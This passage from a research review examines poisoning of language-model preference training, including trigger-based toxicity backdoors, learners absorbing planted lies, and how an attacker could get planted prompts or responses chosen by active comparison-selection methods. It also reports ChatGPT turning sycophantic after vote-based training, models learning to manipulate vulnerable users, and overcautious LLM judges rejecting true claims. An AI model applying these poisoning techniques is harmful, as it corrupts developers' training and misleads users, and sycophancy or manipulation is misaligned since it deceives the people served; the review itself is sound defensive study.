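The researchers attacked LLaMA-2-7B and three smaller GPT-Neo models, which the paper calls GPT-3. They prompted the trained models with 700 toxic comments and used a classifier to score the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for the GPT-Neo models when the comment contained the trigger. "Random" means the attacker planted arbitrary sentences containing the trigger.

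| Parameters | Source of ordinary prompts | No attack | Random | Picked sentences | Calculated additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | Reddit | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.346 |
| 2.7 billion | Daily dialogue | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.201 | 0.252 |
| 1.3 billion | Reddit | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.290 | 0.321 |
| 1.3 billion | Daily dialogue | 0.164 | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.199 |
| 125 million | Reddit | 0.225 | 0.302 | 0.340 | 0.298 |
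| 125 million | Daily dialogue | 0.222 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.243 |

Calculated additions made the model more toxic than the unattacked model in all six cases, but more toxic than random sentences did in only four. Picked sentences twice left the model less toxic than the unattacked model.

In the headline result, with 1% of the prompts poisoned by calculated additions, LLaMA-2's toxicity score rose from 0.078 without the trigger to 0.254 with it, an increase of about 227%. The score with the trigger was lower at larger doses, at 0.179 with 5% of the prompts poisoned and 0.217 with 50%. Because 40 poisoned prompts had more effect than 2,000, chance probably accounts for part of the 227% increase.

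The effect on other users is also narrower than the percentages suggest. Every test prompt was a toxic comment, so the scores do not show how the model would answer a polite question about the same politician. The reward models were public classifiers for toxicity or sentiment, which may be easier to mislead than a reward model trained on broad human preferences. Chen and colleagues accept that a better reward model would weaken the attack. They add that stronger assistants may refuse many of the prompts, so an attacker could have to search through many prompts to find ones that work.

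In the name of the paper's first method, "selection-based" refers to the attacker choosing sentences. The study assumes that a given fraction of the attacker's prompts enters training, with no selection by the developer. It too shows harm once items are included, but does not show that an attacker can get an item selected.

### A learner that selects surprising claims

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), a follow-up to *LLM Hypnosis*, includes selection but not votes. The experiments fed small language models a stream of true and false claims. Each model trained only on surprising claims, roughly those where it gave each word or word fragment in the answer a probability below 37%. A false claim that contradicts what the model has learned is surprising almost by definition, so this rule tends to select it.

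Lies made up about 25% of the stream in the main comparison. The learner that selected claims by surprise absorbed 99.5% of the lies about known facts, compared with 88.9% for a learner that picked the same number of claims at random. But selecting by surprise did not increase the overall share of lies in the training data. Both learners trained on about 255 lies per 1,000 claims, an enrichment factor of 1. Most of the true claims were about invented people, so they were as new and surprising to the model as the lies. In a stream of mostly familiar material, fewer true claims would be surprising, so the factor should be higher.

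Training directly on claims also worked far better in free answers than voting had. The learner that relied on surprise repeated 98% of the lies about known facts when asked the same question, but repeated them much less often when the question was reworded.

Adding a simulated judge that had to approve each claim, and was right 90% of the time, reduced the 98% to 14%. Real language models used as judges were overcautious and rejected true claims that came without a source. A filter without a judge held back whatever the original model confidently contradicted, but it had the same difficulty as the anomaly filters for images. It could tell lies from facts about unfamiliar people fairly well, but was almost no better than guessing at telling lies from genuine updates to known facts. Consulting trusted sources recovered those updates until the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the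 lies, after which the system did worse than the judge alone.

### What developers check

Votes can cause trouble even without an attacker, as OpenAI found in April 2025. After an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its training, ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update had looked good in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

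OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. These measures address sincere votes that reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's later, fuller account does not discuss votes cast in bad faith.

Cursor says that the signal from its users is noisy and that it needs large batches to make progress. Large batches dilute one user's influence, but Hilel and colleagues' results suggest that dilution is a weak defence when the poisoned items all push the model in the same direction. Cursor also runs each new model through evaluation suites before release, but these would catch a preference for one insecure habit only if they tested for it.

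A limit on votes per account would help only if it were strict. An attacker with six accounts could submit the 200 poisoned items used in the main *LLM Hypnosis* tests without any account exceeding InstructGPT's average of 38 prompts per user. To defend against their attack, Chen and colleagues propose having several reward models check high-scoring responses and rejecting any that at least one model flags as harmful, although an attacker could search for responses that none of them flags.

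Another option is to bring back an independent annotator. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on simulated users' votes learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users, and it suggests letting outside annotators veto the votes. An attacker would then lose sole control of the labels on the responses that annotators reviewed. The annotators would have to check facts and code, which takes longer than identifying a dog in an image, and a developer with millions of votes could afford to have them review only a few.

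## Planted prompts and responses when preference comparisons are chosen actively

In the studies of user feedback, every poisoned vote went straight into training. A developer who pays people to compare responses can afford far fewer comparisons than its users' prompts could supply, so it has a reason to choose which prompts to send to annotators, which two responses to show for each prompt, or both. An outsider who supplies prompts then has to get them selected, as the attackers who planted pictures did, and might gain the same advantage from the selection rule.

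### How current methods choose comparisons

Most of these methods predict a person's choice with the Bradley-Terry model, as ordinary preference tuning does. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

A single reward model gives one value of d for a prompt, without indicating how uncertain that value is. Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models on the same comparisons and measuring how much their predictions differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls such ensembles the predominant approach. Developers often save compute by having the models share one large network and differ only in their small heads.

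*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for choosing which response pairs to annotate. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each of 100 heads gives every pair a preference probability, and the annotator receives the pair whose probability varies most between heads. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The probabilities varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

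The method matched conventional training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Part of that gain came from updating the models continuously, which the conventional method did not do. Each prompt received one comparison, and the researchers left the choice of prompts to future work.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) chooses which prompts to send to the annotator. A language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of the 20 heads in an ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. If vⱼ is the share of votes for response j, the prompt's score is the vote entropy, −Σ vⱼ ln vⱼ. The score is 0 when all the heads agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two responses. In each batch of 128 prompts, those that score above a cut-off go to the annotator, and the ensemble labels most of the rest. On a small Llama model, AERO reached about the same quality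 with 27,300 comparisons as its closest competitor did with 45,300.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses a third score, w − |d|, where d is the estimated reward difference and w is the margin of error around it. Suppose the estimates for two pairs are 3 ± 2 and 0.5 ± 1. The first is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so it is already clear which response is better, and the pair scores −1. The second range includes zero, so the better response is still uncertain. That pair scores 0.5, and the learner selects it for comparison.

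Developers may decide that active selection isn't worth the trouble and choose at random instead, which gives an attacker no selection rule to exploit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a learner that chose the prompts with the highest response entropy, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. On models with up to seven billion parameters, the learner was hardly better than random choice at producing preferred answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. But when AERO's designers replaced their own selection score with random choice of the same share of prompts, their model got worse.

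### A tie and an unfamiliar prompt

A learner can be uncertain about a pair because the two responses are about equally good (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has little data on prompts of that kind (epistemic uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

In this invented example, four reward models score three pairs of responses. Pair A is two equally good poems on a familiar theme. Pair B is a right and a wrong answer to a familiar type of arithmetic problem. Pair C is two answers to a question on a subject that none of the earlier comparisons covered.

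| Pair | Reward differences from the four models | Average probability | Entropy of the average | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| C | 3, 2, −1, −2 | 0.56 | 0.687 | 0.37 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the four probabilities. A learner that selects by entropy narrowly chooses A. A learner that selects by disagreement chooses C and ranks A last, because all four models predict a tie for A. Exact ties are rare. If all four models had predicted a difference of 0.3 for A, its entropy would have been 0.682 and both learners would have chosen C.

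An annotator's answer on A is close to random, so the models learn nothing from it. Whichever response the annotator prefers on C, two of the models predicted wrongly and will change.

Vote entropy alone does not separate the two cases. Four models with reward differences of 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01 split their votes as evenly as they do over C, although all four give the two responses nearly equal rewards. AERO therefore also calculates the entropy of each head's prediction and drops any pair whose average exceeds 0.6, which means that a typical head gives a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The average is 0.69 for A and 0.38 for C, so this filter would remove A and keep C.

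The filter can remove examples that are not real ties, because a head that has learned little may give them probabilities near 0.5 too. When Singhal and colleagues switched the filter on after eight rounds of training, it at first removed far more examples than the five to ten per round it removed later. Some of the early ones were probably not real ties.

Some learners don't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studies models that score single steps of reasoning, found that the two complement each other as selection signals. A learner that used both could still choose a tied comparison.

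### Getting a planted prompt selected

No one appears to have tested a planted prompt against any of these methods, so how an attack would work must be inferred from the formulas, starting with selection.

To exploit entropy selection, an attacker needs a prompt with two equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour. The attacker can write one without knowing anything about the model. Labelling such prompts does not make the learner less likely to select them, because honest annotators split evenly and the predicted probability stays near 50%. Müller and Böttinger produced the same effect in image classification with contradictory labels on pictures that looked alike to the network. The attack only wastes labels, but that may be enough when the labelling budget is small.

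Zhao and Jun's score is also vulnerable to ties. Their simpler algorithm may send the same pair to annotators repeatedly until the winner is clear. Ignoring constants, a pair with a true reward difference of ε takes about 1/ε² labels to settle, or 100 labels for a difference of 0.1 and 10,000 for a difference of 0.01. The proofs assume that no pair is exactly tied. If an attacker planted an exact tie, each label would narrow the estimated range of the reward difference, but the range would normally still include zero. Once the learner had settled all the other pairs, it would use every remaining label on the tied pair. A limit on labels per pair would prevent this, though an attacker could plant many ties.

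Selecting comparisons on which reward-model heads disagree makes ties less likely to be selected and favours unfamiliar subjects. An attacker can easily supply unfamiliar subjects by asking about an obscure hobby or writing in a rare dialect. But the heads may not disagree about them, because heads trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. The attacker cannot check whether they disagree, because a chat service shows its answers but not its reward models' scores. The attacker therefore has less than black-box access, as usually defined, to the model that does the selecting.

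Other scores are easier to estimate from outside because they depend on the language model's own answers. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) generates several answers to each reasoning problem and sends annotators the problems where the most common answer has the smallest share. Anyone who can use the model can estimate that share by giving it the same problem ten times and counting the matching answers. The entropy score that Oh and colleagues tested is the average negative log-probability of whole responses. In their formula, each additional word adds to the total, so a request for a long story would tend to score higher than a request for a fact.

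CoAct could help an attacker in two other ways. First, it sends annotators some problems that the model answers consistently, choosing those whose features lie farthest from problems already verified. An easy but odd problem would fit this rule, which resembles the one Lin and colleagues used for pictures. Second, if the annotator confirms the model's answer, the model may use the problem as an example for writing new problems, which it then labels itself. A planted problem could therefore influence training well beyond its own label.

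An attacker can gain more when the learner is more selective. Over three runs, AERO processed 192,000 prompts and requested 81,800 comparisons, about 43%. Even if it selected every planted prompt, their share of the comparisons would be only about 2.3 times their share of the prompts. For ALA's pictures, with a budget of 1% per round, the maximum was 100 times. The DeepMind method requests a comparison for every prompt, so the two shares are equal.

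Most prompts that AERO does not send to the annotator still enter training, as confident items did on SageMaker. The ensemble labelled about 100,000 pairs in those three runs, and in a separate check its labels matched the annotator's 76.4% of the time. A planted prompt on which all the heads were confidently wrong would get a wrong label without anyone seeing it. These labels train only the language model, so the error would not spread to the ensemble.

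### Whether an honest preference can serve the attacker

Here an independent annotator chooses between the responses, so the attacker needs honest choices that teach the model something harmful.

This is harder than it was with pictures. In Double-Cross, a pattern that appeared only on acceptable adverts became a sign of acceptability. A trigger phrase in a prompt appears with both responses. Suppose the reward consists of a part a(x) that depends only on the prompt and a part b(x, y) that depends on the response as well. The difference is then

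[a(x) + b(x, y₁)] − [a(x) + b(x, y₂)] = b(x, y₁) − b(x, y₂),

and the prompt's own part cancels out. The comparison cannot teach the reward model that the phrase is good in itself.

Planted prompts can teach a model that a certain kind of response is better when a particular phrase is present. An attacker who wanted curt answers about a particular phone could plant questions that mention the phone and need only one word in reply. Annotators would rightly prefer the short answers, and the model might learn to be brief whenever the phone comes up. Every label would be correct, so this would be the counterpart of a clean-label backdoor. The attack would work only for behaviour that people prefer in some setting, which excludes much of what an attacker might want.

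After a few of the comparisons were labelled, all the heads in the ensemble would also agree that short answers win on these questions, and the learner would stop selecting the rest. Something similar probably happened to ALA's pictures after the first round. AERO and the DeepMind method update their models after every batch of 128 or 64 prompts, so the attacker has little time before the models learn from the planted comparisons. Double-Cross could get a whole round of pictures labelled before the model learned from any of them.

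Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. In these comparisons, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels out, so a trigger phrase in the prompt could raise the reward by itself. The danger is probably small, because a bonus shared by every response to a prompt does not train the language model to favour one response over another.

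Annotators' honest mistakes are another source of suitable labels. They should be common on obscure subjects, where annotators cannot easily check a fluent wrong answer, and disagreement between heads steers the learner towards such subjects. The attacker still cannot determine which response the mistakes favour. The published experiments did not measure human mistakes because they used automatic judges. AERO's annotator was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and Asghari and colleagues simulated people's choices with a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

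### When the developer's own model writes the responses

In both methods, the responses come from the model being trained. An outsider can influence them only through the prompt, by setting the subject and format or, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, by asking the model to choose between two statements. The outsider cannot write a response, decide which responses the annotator sees, or cast the vote.

Generating many responses gives the attacker some of this control back. If the model gives the answer the attacker wants 5% of the time, the chance that at least one response contains it is about 10% with two responses and 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶) with 16. The learner then selects a pair on which the heads disagree, and a rare answer with a different meaning from the rest is a good candidate, as "Neutral" was. So a method designed to find informative contrasts would probably show annotators unusual answers more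 often than random choice would. But if the answer is bad, an honest annotator will reject it, and training will make it rarer.

### When the responses come from other people's models

Outsiders can plant responses more directly when a developer collects responses from many models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected one response to each prompt from each of 30 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who published a popular open-weight model could train it to produce the responses they wanted to plant.

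With 30 responses there are 435 possible pairs, and 29 of them contain any given model's response. If pairs were chosen at random, that model would appear in one comparison in 15. If its responses always suited the selection rule, it would appear in every comparison, 15 times as often.

Which planted responses are likely to be selected depends on how the rule scores pairs. InfoMax, one scoring method the researchers tested, chooses the pair with the widest range of plausible probabilities that one response beats the other. DeltaUCB, their own method, chooses the pair where that probability could plausibly be highest, so it tends to match a very good response with a very poor one, as in pair B of the example. DeltaUCB improved the average score on four tests by 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random choice and 0.016 for InfoMax. A developer who followed these results would select for large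 differences in quality, so an attacker who had prepared ties would fail.

An attacker could then succeed by planting bad responses. Suppose the attacker's model writes poor answers that all mention a competitor's product. The learner pairs them with good answers, the annotators correctly reject them, and the reward model may learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions the product. The spammer who filled messages with ordinary words relied on the same effect. Responses from the other 29 models should weaken this effect, because some good answers would mention the product too. The attacker's model would also have to be consistently poor without the developer dropping it from the collection.

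### Feature collision under a reward head

Müller and Böttinger's attack required a frozen network with a small trained head. Reward models can have the same structure. Melikidze and colleagues put an ensemble of small heads on a shared, frozen network, and the best methods that Shen and colleagues tested use the features that enter a model's last layer. No one has tried feature collision on reward models, but whether it carries over can be worked out mathematically.

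Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the feature vectors of the two responses. A one-layer reward head depends only on φ₁ − φ₂, and the information that a comparison adds, in the measure Shen and colleagues use, is

p(1 − p)(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability. If an attacker made both responses collide at one point, their difference would be zero. Every head would give them equal rewards and a probability of exactly 0.5. The pair would have the highest possible entropy and no ensemble disagreement, and it would add no information. A learner that selected by entropy would take it, while one that selected by disagreement or information would ignore it. Training on the label would not move a one-layer head at all, so the harm would again be a wasted label.

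A closer counterpart of the picture attack would use many pairs that share one non-zero difference. Annotators would prefer the first response in half of the pairs and the second in the rest. The head could fit these labels only by giving that difference no weight, so it would lose whatever it had learned about the difference. The pairs would still attract a learner that selects by entropy. But the members of an ensemble would come to agree on 50%, so a learner that selects by their disagreement would become less likely to choose the pairs.

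Either version would be difficult to build. An attacker can move a picture's features towards a target by changing each pixel slightly, but text changes by whole words, and a changed word may alter which response the annotator prefers. The attacker would also have to know the frozen network and write the responses. The network may not be frozen at all. Asghari and colleagues keep training theirs as labels arrive, and unfreezing the extractor removed the effect of the 2021 attack. This attack seems the least likely of the picture attacks to carry over to preference comparisons.

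### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have planted items in a pool of preference comparisons and measured how often an active learner selected them. Research on poisoned preferences has mostly assumed that the data go straight into training. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injected a few poisoned comparisons that made a language model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably, with success rates above 95% in many experiments. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing collection. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the attacker can only reverse labels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who adapt as training proceeds, and notes that outsiders have a chance to attack because feedback usually comes from ordinary users.

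The closest test of selection is in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied automatic raters that keep only the best-written examples for fine-tuning. It involved no comparisons or annotators. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 ordinary ones. When the rater discarded 90% of the data, it removed all the openly harmful examples but kept 91% or 92% of those the researchers had made by optimising harmful material to score well.

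About 200 examples remained after that filtering, so the poisoned share rose from 5% to about 46%. This is an enrichment factor of about 9, close to the maximum of 10 for a filter that keeps a tenth of the data. The surviving examples still weakened the models' safety training. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three models' answers to dangerous requests had an average harmfulness between 3.30 and 4.01, compared with about 1.7 after training on clean data filtered the same way.

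Optimised examples that passed selection did not always make a model more harmful. When the researchers started from harmless-looking material, the rater kept 83% to 85% of the optimised examples, but one of the three models became no more harmful than it did with clean data.

The result shows that an attacker can satisfy a selection rule and preserve the harm, even under strict filtering. It is weaker evidence about active learning, because quality raters and uncertainty scores select for different properties. A quality rater gives high scores to text that looks good, so the changes that get an example selected also help to disguise it. Uncertainty scores are high for ties and unfamiliar material, which annotators may find odd or refuse to judge. A rater's scores also stay fixed during training, so a hundred similar examples can all pass, whereas an active learner's scores change after each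 update, and labels on a few planted items can make it less likely to select the others.

The two also differ in how well an attack transfers to another system. The examples that Li and colleagues optimised against one rater also survived well under two others, probably because raters largely agree on what good writing is. ALA's pictures lost their advantage when the learner used a different model from the one they were tuned on. Planted prompts might transfer better than those pictures, which depended on the exact position of one model's decision boundary. The prompts' uncertainty would come from a real tie or a rare subject, which other reward models should also be uncertain about. An experimenter could check this with little effort by scoring the same prompts with several separately trained ensembles and comparing the rankings.
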